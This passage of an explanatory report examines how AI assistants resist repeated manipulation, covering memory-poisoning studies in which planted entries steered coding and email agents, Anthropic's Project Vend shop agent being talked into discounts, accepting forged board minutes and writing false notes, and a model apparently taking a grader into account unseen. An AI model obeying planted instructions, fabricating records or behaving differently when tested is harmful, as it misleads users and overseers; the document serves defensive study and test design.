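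Reasoning can lower p, the chance in the earlier calculation that an attempt succeeds, but a failed attempt doesn't lower the chance of the next one. If the attempts by OpenAI's human testers had been independent and equally likely to succeed, an average of 11.0 attempts per success would mean a 9.1 percent chance each time, and the average of 22.6 at the highest level of reasoning would mean 4.4 percent. The chance of success within ten attempts would then fall from 61 to 36 percent, but within a hundred attempts it would be about 99 percent or higher at either level. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts differ in difficulty and testers learn as they go.

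Reasoning can produce something like suspicion within a session. If a user asks for a dangerous recipe first as a chemist, then as a novelist and then as a grieving grandson, the model can notice the pattern as long as all three requests are in its context window. If the user opens a new chat for each request, the model can't notice the pattern because it doesn't see the earlier requests.

A model could still reason in every session that the user may have tried before, and a developer could instruct it to do so. But without a record of earlier attempts, it would have to suspect honest users as much as manipulative ones. That would make it more suspicious overall (a change in response bias) without making it better at telling the two apart (discrimination). The message itself may contain a clue, as when a caller answers the widow's questions before she can ask them, but a real bank employee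 might do that too.

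## Memory that lasts across sessions

Persistent memory can help a model the way a notebook by the telephone would help the widow even if she forgot every call. After hanging up on the false bank official, she could write down the date, his story and what he asked for, then read the page when the phone next rang.

Storage helps only if the model notices the attempt, records it correctly, links it to a person or a tactic, retrieves the record in time, and acts on it. If each step works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five work in only about 33 percent of cases. In the earlier calculation, a target that halved the manipulator's chance after every failed attempt kept his total chance of success to 9 percent. If the target did this after only a third of the failures, his total chance would rise to about 25 percent.

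### Where the record fails

Successful manipulation usually looks like an ordinary request, so a model is most likely to miss the attempts it most needs to record. An assistant tricked into paying a thief won't find out unless someone tells it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in the memory files of two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the instruction that would have exposed a private key. But in nine of ten trials, it followed one that looked like routine setup and installed an outdated software package with known security flaws.

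A model can also detect a manipulation attempt but record it inaccurately. In some memory systems, a second model condenses each exchange into short facts and merges them with older ones. This could turn "A customer claimed a discount that nobody had approved" into "the customer gets a discount", which is worse than no record.

Suppose the widow writes "deep voice, safe account" in her notebook. That helps if the same man calls again or someone else tells the same story, but not if a different man calls with a story about her grandson. If she writes "people who phone about money" instead, the note covers both men, but it also covers her real bank.

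The system also has to retrieve the record when it is needed. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares four common memory designs. One keeps the recent conversation and drops the oldest text when the context window is full. Another searches past conversations for the eight passages most similar to the user's current message. This works well for a question about last month's flight, but it can miss a manipulator's earlier messages if he has changed his story and made the new one as different as possible. A third design shows the model its whole list of notes at every turn, which solves the problem as long as the list stays short.

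Even then, the model may ignore what it reads, just as the models tested by Kanaan and colleagues often acted on notices they had rated as not credible.

### The shop that kept giving discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows several of these failures in a very small but real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window.

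The customers were Anthropic's own staff, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes. Many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

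One employee asked why Claudius offered staff 25 percent off when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic does not report whether Claudius wrote the decision in its notes, so it may have failed to record the decision, retrieve it or act on it. The company describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase. It also suspects that training to be helpful had made the model far too ready to grant requests, a problem that better notes would not fix.

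The notes were not always true either. For about a day, Claudius claimed to be a human who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team, which never took place, where it learned that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to work. Nobody had planted the false entry, and a model that consulted it later could not have told it from the true ones.

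### Why the discounts fell

In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing prices, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius, setting sales targets and having to approve financial decisions.

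After the supervisor arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. The supervisor may not deserve the credit, because it refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale, so these had evidently replaced some of the discounts and giveaways. The shop did stop losing money in most weeks, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the supervisor, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

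Anthropic gives more credit to the fixed procedures, the research tools and better prompts. It adds that customers were tiring of pressing for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. In one such trick, an employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted to name the supervisor "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this, and after a further suggestion about the name, it announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual head of the business. The people running the project had to take back control.

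The customer records are the change closest to a memory of manipulation, but nobody can isolate their effect because the new models, tools, procedures and supervisor arrived in overlapping stages and Anthropic ran no comparison shop without the records. Anthropic also doesn't describe a case in which a record of one trick helped Claudius resist the next. Project Vend is therefore weak evidence for memory as a defense and somewhat better evidence for procedures.

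Anthropic aptly compares procedures to institutional memory. They avoid the failures above because a person has already noticed the problem, worked out the lesson and put it where the model will read it every time. A rule to look up the cost before quoting a price also applies to honest and dishonest customers alike, so the model can follow it without accusing anyone. But procedures cover only what somebody foresaw, and nobody had written one for contested elections.

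### Forged minutes in a newsroom

Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at The Wall Street Journal. Within days, according to the reporter's account in the AI Incident Database, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes". Futurism reports that one staff member convinced it that charging for goods broke the newspaper's policy. The supervisor eventually ended the free offers.

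A reporter came back with forged documents, including, according to To Vima, minutes in which a board suspended the supervisor's power of approval and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news on to the supervisor, the two discussed it, and the supervisor accepted it, so everything was free again.

This was repeated manipulation in the full sense, because the reporters saw what had stopped them and aimed the next attempt at it. The supervisor had good reason to check the next claim about the rules, having just dealt with a false one. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have gone wrong because its context window had filled up. If so, storing more would not have helped unless something selected the relevant entries. The newsroom is hard to compare with the office because the people and their determination differed, but it supports the suspicion that tired customers explain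 part of the office's improvement.

### A notebook that strangers can write in

Persistent memory also adds a weakness. An assistant reads emails, web pages and documents from strangers, and some of that text can end up in its memory. An attacker who gets one false entry stored may not have to try again, because the software can retrieve it in later sessions as if it were the user's own wish.

Das and colleagues measured this with a simulated email assistant and an automated attacker that refined its messages. Without persistent memory, the attack succeeded in 5 percent of runs against Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none against GPT-5-mini. With memory, it succeeded in up to 100 percent of runs against Gemini and 85 percent against GPT-5-mini, depending on the design, even when 100 harmless sessions separated the malicious email from the data theft. False entries in these systems showed no steady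 decline, unlike the lessons that people forget.

Switching the memory off as a remedy would make the model much worse at tasks that rely on it. Across seven kinds of task, most of which required remembering something, Gemini's average score was 18 percent without memory and between 74 and 99 percent with it.

The evidence conflicts on how easily a stranger can write to an assistant's memory. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult with Claude and GPT models, so they began their experiments with files that already contained the harmful text. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, got DeepSeek and Qwen models to store false entries in about 70 percent of cases. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored most of the claims they planted. Those claims looked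 like plausible updates to office routines, and how ordinary an entry looks may matter as much as the model.

Stored text can steer a model even when nothing in it is malicious. Ma and colleagues gave an assistant's memory a writing convention that called for adding a short section on risks to its documents. The assistant added the section in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for it. That fell to four tasks when the memory also held a general policy against unrequested additions, and to none when the user's instructions overrode the convention. Both remedies work only if somebody anticipates the unwanted behavior.

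### Warnings come too late for stored entries

Huang and colleagues tested a reminder placed before and after each user request. In it, they told the assistant not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask before acting on a stored rule if doing so might disclose information. The table shows the results for calendar tasks, averaged over three models. Claude Code and OpenClaw are programs that let a model work with files and other software.

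| What happened | Claude Code, no reminder | Claude Code, reminder | OpenClaw, no reminder | OpenClaw, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored a false rule from an image | 66% | 2% | 50% | 0% |
| Stored a false rule from a PDF | 83% | 7% | 53% | 0% |
| Stored a false rule from plain text | 97% | 84% | 100% | 67% |
| Acted on a rule already stored | 97% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

The reminder stopped nearly all false entries from images and PDFs but did much less against plain text. Huang and colleagues think plain text is generally more dangerous because it goes straight into the task, while the assistant has to open an image or PDF with a tool and is then more likely to treat the contents as untrusted. The reminder made almost no difference once a rule was in memory, even though half of the reminder dealt with that situation. An operator who discovers such an attack therefore has to find and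 remove the old entries as well as warn the model about new ones.

Models don't reliably do this cleaning themselves. Opus 4.7 was among the most resistant models that Gadgil and colleagues tested, yet it left the planted text in place in more than 90 percent of multi-session runs. When it recognized a planted rule to advertise a credit card, it typically ignored the rule, told the user and offered to delete it. This caution is reasonable because an assistant that deletes freely might erase the user's real wishes. But a weaker model that later opens the same files may obey the rule. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted a planted rule that would have exposed a private key, and added their own rule against revealing secrets.

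In a few cases, one attack seemed to make a model more likely to resist the next. Opus 4.7 installed the outdated package in seven of ten trials when the instruction to do so was the first planted instruction it encountered, but in none when it had refused the key-exposing rule in an earlier session. GPT-5.5 installed it in five trials and none, respectively. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the first attack made the models more suspicious. But Opus had left the rule in its files, so it probably read the rule again and may have treated it as a sign of tampering. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such effect. Each combination had ten trials, so the pattern should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

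### Remembering a claim without obeying it

Ma and colleagues built ZoneClaw, a system that lets an assistant remember what strangers say without treating it as an instruction. It divides memory into a fixed policy, trusted working notes, and outside claims recorded with their sources. One process reads outside material and records claims but can't act on them, while another acts for the user but has no access to those claims. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted notes only if the claim agrees with something an attacker can't edit.

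Across four models, this reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 trials to 6, and the assistant still completed the user's task in 458. In a separate check, the gatekeeper let every harmless fact through in 30 trials and blocked the malicious instruction in another 30. When the researchers stopped it from consulting the trusted notes, it approved false claims in 46 of 60 trials. The protection evidently came mostly from checking claims against an independent record, much as calling her bank protects the widow more than judging the caller's tone.

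A small experiment also tested repetition, which makes claims seem truer to people. In each of ten daily sessions, the assistant received a new legitimate fact and a reworded version of the same planted rule. Without the separation, the assistant obeyed the rule after the first session and at every later check. With the separation, it stored the rule but never acted on it. The researchers ran the experiment only three times. If the separation failed half the time, three clean runs would still happen by luck one time in eight.

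The protection slowed the assistant, which took 177 seconds on one task instead of 78. Its average score on 30 ordinary tasks was 47.0 percent instead of 50.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The prototype enforces the separation through each process's instructions and tool permissions, not through the operating system, so a flaw in the instructions or permissions could undo it.

Das and colleagues compared four simpler defenses. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the memory that searches past conversations. Usefulness is the average score over the seven kinds of task.

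| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Store only what the user wrote | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after reading outside material | 5% | 71% |
| Keep each entry very short | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending once outside material is involved | 0% | 71% |

An average across tasks can hide one that no longer works at all. For example, an assistant that isn't allowed to send anything after reading the inbox can't reply to an email, which is most of what some people want from it. Das and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a defense based on which tasks must keep working.

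Two of these defenses can also keep the assistant from recording manipulation attempts. An assistant that stores nothing after reading outside material can't note that the material contained an attack, and one that stores only the user's words can do so only if the user mentions the attack. ZoneClaw's store of outside claims would be a better place for such notes, because it keeps both the claim and its source.

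In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose keeping outside content in memory sealed until a person or another model confirms the exact text. Users can pool their confirmations, so an entry that enough of them approve becomes available to everyone without further checks. An attacker could recruit accomplices to approve false entries or reject good ones. To guard against malicious rejections, later users review rejected entries before the system removes them. The design's mathematical proofs assume that whatever someone confirms deserves trust, so they don't cover a manipulator who talks the user into confirming an entry.

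### When the model knows the user

Even an accurate memory can help a manipulator if it records that the model gave in to him before, just as the earlier agreement helped in Boots's experiment. Gadgil and colleagues found a similar effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the key-exposing rule in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. The researchers attribute this to the code from the first session, which was still in the project and made adding the same lines again look normal.

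Friendly familiarity with a user may also make models more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without that context. With it, models were generally more inclined to tell people they were right. Stored user profiles had the largest effect, an increase of 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models, and excessive agreement differs from helping with a forbidden request. A tester could measure the risk of such help directly by giving a model a long, pleasant and genuine history with a user, then having that user ask for something the model should refuse.

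### What the operator can remember

The company that runs a model can connect sessions that the model handles separately. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had split their work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation over about ten days, closed accounts as they identified them, and notified the affected organizations.

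Anthropic's August 2025 misuse report describes a criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organizations. The company closed the criminal's accounts, trained an automated filter to recognize similar activity, and gave technical details to the authorities. Anthropic thus kept its record of the person and the tactic, and its warning to others, outside the model. Such reports cover only the cases a company caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

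*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few attacks. The researchers took a single example of each jailbreak strategy and had a language model write many variations on it. Their best method trained a separate filter on these variations to screen users' messages before the model answered them. The success rate of attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the known strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered strategies that the defender had not seen.

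Those are large reductions, but a persistent attacker can overcome the smaller one. Suppose a strategy works 30 percent of the time and the attempts are independent. A 240-fold reduction lowers the success rate to 0.125 percent per attempt, which gives the attacker a 6 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. A 15-fold reduction lowers it to 2 percent, which gives a 64 percent chance. The filter therefore works best alongside something that limits the number of attempts, such as closing accounts.

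*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a separate filter. The developers write rules for which content to allow and which to block, have a model generate training examples from these rules, and train filters on the examples. When a new kind of attack appears, they can revise the rules and retrain the filters without retraining the main model. The filters run on every message, so they need no retrieval. Somebody still has to notice the first attack, and until then it works in every conversation.

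### Limits of the operator's records

A manipulator whose account is banned can open another. The operator can look for signs that two accounts belong to the same person, such as a shared payment card or very similar messages, but a careful manipulator changes those too. Records of tactics are more likely than records of people to remain useful after a manipulator switches accounts.

The operator can link attempts made weeks apart only if it keeps conversations and ties them to individuals. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and have good reason to want those conversations deleted. A short retention period protects these users, but it also lets an attacker wait until the record of earlier attempts has expired. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will store none of their conversations, so those customers have to keep any records themselves.

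Lasting records also preserve mistaken suspicions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 users are manipulators, and that a detector flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 manipulators and 999 honest people, so about 92 percent of those flagged have done nothing wrong. A novelist flagged for asking about poisons would lose only one answer if the system kept no memory, but if it does, she may get guarded answers in every later session and never learn why. If operators share their lists, other services will treat her as a suspect too. Operators could limit the damage by making flags expire or by requiring human review before any ban.

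None of this applies when a manipulator runs a model with published weights on his own computer. No company sees his attempts, and he can delete the history, try again as often as his hardware allows, or train the model to stop refusing. But a business that offers customers an assistant built on the same model is the operator, so it has to keep these records itself or do without them.

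## Testing whether a defense holds against repeated attempts

A business may give its assistant a memory, a warning or more training to protect against someone who repeatedly tries to manipulate it. A better way to test such a defense is to follow one manipulator through a series of sessions and compare versions of the assistant that differ only in that defense. Making one attempt per case can't show whether the defense holds against repeated attempts, and neither can making many attempts on a model that keeps no memory of them.

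Suppose an assistant pays a small firm's suppliers. It reads the firm's email and keeps the list of suppliers' bank accounts. A scammer wants it to replace a supplier's account number with his own.

### Harm, budget and held-out tactics

The tester first defines the harm as something a program can check, such as whether the account number on the list has changed, because people may disagree about whether the assistant "fell for the story". She then sets limits on the attacker before the test begins, so that she can't stop whenever the result looks good. The limits cover how many attempts he gets, what he learns after each one, and whether he can practice on a copy of the assistant. In this example, he may send one email a day for 20 days, he sees any reply, and he has no copy.

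Next, she divides the manipulative tactics into those the developers may use for warnings and training and those she keeps for the test. The test tactics must differ from the training tactics in more than wording. If the training covers false deadlines and impersonated managers, the test might include a swindler who spends two weeks asking for small, harmless favors. When Kanaan and colleagues let the examples in their prompts overlap with the test items, two of three models appeared better at telling genuine information from machine-written stories than they were.

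A tester should also read the test items. When people checked samples of the real attacks that Kanaan and colleagues used, all 50 fraudulent text messages told the reader to do something specific, but only 30 of 50 fact-checked false claims did. An assistant can't carry out an instruction that isn't there, so items without one can make it look safer than it is.

### An honest twin for every attack

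Every manipulative request in the test needs an honest counterpart with a similar topic, tone and urgency. If a swindler writes that a supplier has changed banks and needs its money by Friday, a real supplier should truthfully write much the same thing in another case. The assistant also needs a way to tell the two apart, such as calling a phone number on file. Otherwise even an assistant with perfect judgment could only guess, and the test would measure only response bias.

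Testing models on permitted requests as well as malicious ones can change which model looks better. For its July system card, Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests about computer security, repeating each request ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Claude Opus 5 (92.4 percent compared with 89.0 percent), but Opus 5 carried out more of the permitted ones (99.8 percent compared with 91.6 percent).

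It also helps to test the assistant on the same task without the trick, because an assistant that can't do the task may avoid a trap by never reaching it. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built websites with "dark patterns", designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as an extra item already in the shopping cart. AI agents completed nearly every task on clean copies of the sites, so their failures on the manipulative versions were not due to an inability to do the tasks.

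### Linked sessions

For each case, the tester starts with an empty memory and runs the first session. The software saves whatever it would normally save, and the next session begins from there. The tester should fill the time between attempts with ordinary work, since a memory of only attempted frauds would make the pattern unrealistically easy to spot. Das and colleagues generated this filler from invented people and timelines of their lives. After the last session, the tester erases everything so one case can't affect the next.

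She should finish the series even if the swindler succeeds early, because the assistant's memory may then show that it gave in. That record could make it give in more easily next time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the experiments by Gadgil and colleagues.

Saving a copy of the memory after each session lets her repeat any step. For example, she can send the fifteenth email to an assistant with a record of the previous fourteen attempts and to one without it, and see whether the record changes the response.

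### Switching defenses on and off

Memory, reasoning and training can each be on or off, which makes eight versions of the assistant. Testing all eight on 200 cases, with 20 sessions per case, would take 32,000 manipulative emails and as many honest ones. A smaller experiment would test only the plain assistant, each defense alone, and all three together. The combined version is worth including because several defenses together may block far more honest requests than any one alone.

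Switching off a defense can also change other things that affect the result. In one test by Kanaan and colleagues, a message on an unrelated subject lowered the credibility ratings that Gemma-2-27B gave, by 0.19 points for machine-written stories and 0.30 for genuine information. A tester should therefore compare a memory full of past attempts with both an empty memory and a memory of the same length full of routine business. If the defense comes from training, the tester should compare the model with one given the same amount of training on honest requests only.

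She also can't assume that a defense helps. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for about 38 percent of dark patterns when it could use 256 tokens for reasoning, and for 71 percent when it could use 16,384. In one task, the model dismissed a pop-up as marketing after brief reasoning, but after long reasoning it took the same pop-up as a hint that the product was good. The rise may exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning, though. With 256 tokens, the model neither completed the task nor fell for the trick in at least 45 percent of runs, so it may often have got stuck before the trick could work.

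### Easy cases fall first

A drop in the swindler's success rate over later sessions doesn't prove that the assistant has learned. The rate can drop just as steeply against an assistant that remembers nothing, because the swindler succeeds at the easy cases first and is left with the harder ones. This seems to have happened in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5.

A tester can also wrongly conclude that the memory is useless. If the swindler improves as fast as the assistant does, his success rate stays level even though the memory is helping.

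To separate the effect of learning from the effect of case difficulty, the tester has to run the same cases with memory on and off. Both versions then start with the same mix of easy and hard cases and face an equally capable attacker. She should compare how many of all 200 cases have been broken by each session. The rate at which unbroken cases break is misleading, because after a few sessions the two versions no longer have the same cases left.

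She can send both versions the same 20 emails, which isolates the effect of the memory, or let the swindler respond to each version separately. The second method is more realistic, but its results also depend on what he learns from the different replies.

### A worked example

Here are invented results for the supplier test, with 200 cases and 20 sessions each.

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
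| Cases broken in the first session | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Cases broken by the last session | 90 (45%) | 24 (12%) |
| Honest requests completed | 96% | 81% |

The two versions do equally well in the first session, as they should, because the memory is still empty. A large difference there would suggest that something else had changed, such as the assistant's instructions.

By the last session, memory has prevented 66 failures, a reduction of 33 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95 percent interval is about 25 to 41 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

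After the first session, the swindler's success rate among cases where the defense has not yet failed averages about 0.4 percent per session with memory and 2.8 percent without it. Someone who tested only the version with memory would see the rate drop from 5 to 0.4 percent and attribute the whole drop to memory, but the rate drops to 2.8 percent even without memory.

With memory, the assistant leaves 15 more of every 100 honest requests unfinished. This suggests that memory makes it more distrustful but no better at telling manipulative requests from honest ones. If every request it doesn't carry out counts as a refusal, these rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 3.7 without memory and 3.5 with it, while response bias (c) moves from −0.1 to −0.9. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the version with memory, because more of its easy cases are still unbroken.

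A cleaner check is to give the version without memory a plain warning, and strengthen the warning until that version also completes only 81 percent of honest requests. If manipulation then succeeds in no more than about 24 cases, the firm could have had the same protection without a memory, while completing just as many honest requests.

Whether memory is worth using depends on how many of the assistant's users are honest. Suppose 1,000 people each send the assistant 20 requests. Memory prevents an average of 0.33 successful frauds per manipulator, but it leaves three more requests unfinished per honest person.

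| Manipulators per 1,000 people | Frauds prevented | Honest requests lost | Honest requests lost per fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 165 | 1,500 | 9 |
| 100 | 33 | 2,700 | 82 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2,970 | 900 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2,997 | about 9,100 |

If an unfinished request costs the firm $2 of an employee's time, and 10 people in 1,000 are manipulators, the memory saves money only if a successful fraud costs more than $1,800. If only one person in 1,000 is a manipulator, that threshold rises to about $18,000. A payment to a fake supplier could easily cost that much, but a discount code wouldn't.

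The table assumes that the assistant becomes equally wary of everyone, as it might if it kept a single memory for all of them. If it keeps a separate record for each person, honest people with no attack on their record may lose very little. The tester should therefore also run some series that contain only honest requests.

### Attackers who adapt

The swindler's emails could come from a fixed collection, or he could adapt them to what the assistant does. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares four models, counts an attack as fixed unless it involves a search against the live target. Even a conversation of several turns is fixed if the follow-up messages don't depend on the model's replies. The paper uses only fixed attacks, partly because adaptive ones cost much more, so it claims to establish only a minimal level of resilience.

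Anthropic warns in its July system card that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks and got past most of 12 published defenses more than 90 percent of the time. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

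*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that some defenses that had done well against fixed attacks failed up to 50 percent of the time against adaptive ones. That figure comes from 40 cases per model that the researchers chose for being vulnerable, so it doesn't estimate how often the defenses would fail in ordinary use.

A failed adaptive attack may be only weak evidence that a defense works. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, tried an automated attacker on its model. The attacker got no signal to help it tell better attacks from worse ones, so the paper sensibly doesn't report its failure as evidence of robustness. Das and colleagues have a language model score each of their attacker's attempts from 1 to 10 and suggest improvements. They then measure the finished attack in an environment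 where the attacker hasn't practiced. A tester can also try the attacker on an undefended assistant first, and look for a better attacker if it fails there too.

A tester should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, because a defense can reduce one without reducing the other. In the July computer test, Anthropic's filter for hidden instructions reduced successful attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.1 to 5.1 percent. But the attacker succeeded at least once in eight of the 14 scenarios with the filter on, compared with seven with it off.

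### When the test changes the behavior

Asking a model to rate a message's credibility can make it act more cautiously, so the tester should leave out any question that wouldn't be part of the finished product.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Some models mention this in their written reasoning. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 wrote that it might be in a test less often than three other recent Claude models did, for reasons that are unclear. However, Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal activity found cases in which Opus 5 seemed to take a grader into account without mentioning one. A tester therefore can't conclude that a model responded as it would in real use just because it didn't mention a test.

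A long series probably makes this problem worse, because 20 suspicious emails to an invented firm give more clues than one. A realistic mailbox with many honest messages should help. After release, the firm could also have employees occasionally send the assistant a harmless imitation of an attack and compare the results with the test results.

### A fair comparison with people

To test whether a model resists repeated manipulation as well as people do, researchers would have to put people through the same series of attempts. Participants would get the same emails, list of suppliers and phone number to call. They would face the same number of attempts over the same number of days, and would remember the earlier ones. They would also need something to lose, since even small stakes made a difference in the experiments by Pantazi and colleagues.

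Searches found no study that subjected people and models to the same repeated manipulation, though one may exist. Several studies compare them on single attempts. Cuvin and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave them the same instructions and websites as the agents they tested. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to real shopping and service sites and tested 29 people and five agents. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people and agents do the same tasks on the same websites, with 16 dark patterns. The table shows how often participants fell for the dark patterns in the first two studies.

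| Study | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, websites built for the test | 31% | 60–79% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, copies of real websites | 33% | 55–71% |
| *SusBench* | 33% | 32–38% |

People did about equally well in both studies, but the agents' results differed, even though three of the underlying models were the same. GPT-5, for example, fell for 89 percent of the designs that faked popularity in the tests by Cuvin and colleagues and 7 percent of those in *SusBench*. The software that let the model use a browser also differed, so the designs may not explain the whole gap. Either study alone would give a misleading idea of how models compare with people. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

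Participants in *SusBench* did 10 to 20 tasks in a row and could have learned from one to the next, but they never faced a manipulator who tried again with a new plan. Four of the 29 suspected that the researchers had planted some of the designs, and one of the four had noticed similar designs on different websites. Twenty attempts at the same fraud would make participants more suspicious of the study, so researchers would need to spread the attempts out and mix them with ordinary tasks.

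*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) comes closest to comparing people and language models over repeated attempts. It compared older language models with human players in trust games. The models differed from people more when the game was repeated than when it was played once. The study was about trust rather than manipulation, but it suggests that results from single attempts may not carry over to repeated ones.

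Researchers can't switch off a participant's memory, but they can compare experienced participants with newcomers. They could record the 20 emails that a swindler sends to one participant, then show the fifteenth to people who have seen none of the others. If newcomers fall for it more often than people who have been through the first fourteen, those people have learned something from the earlier emails. Both groups should also answer an honest email that closely resembles the fifteenth, to show whether experience made people more discerning or only warier. Researchers could run the same test on a model with and without its saved memory, then directly compare how much people and models gain from remembering.
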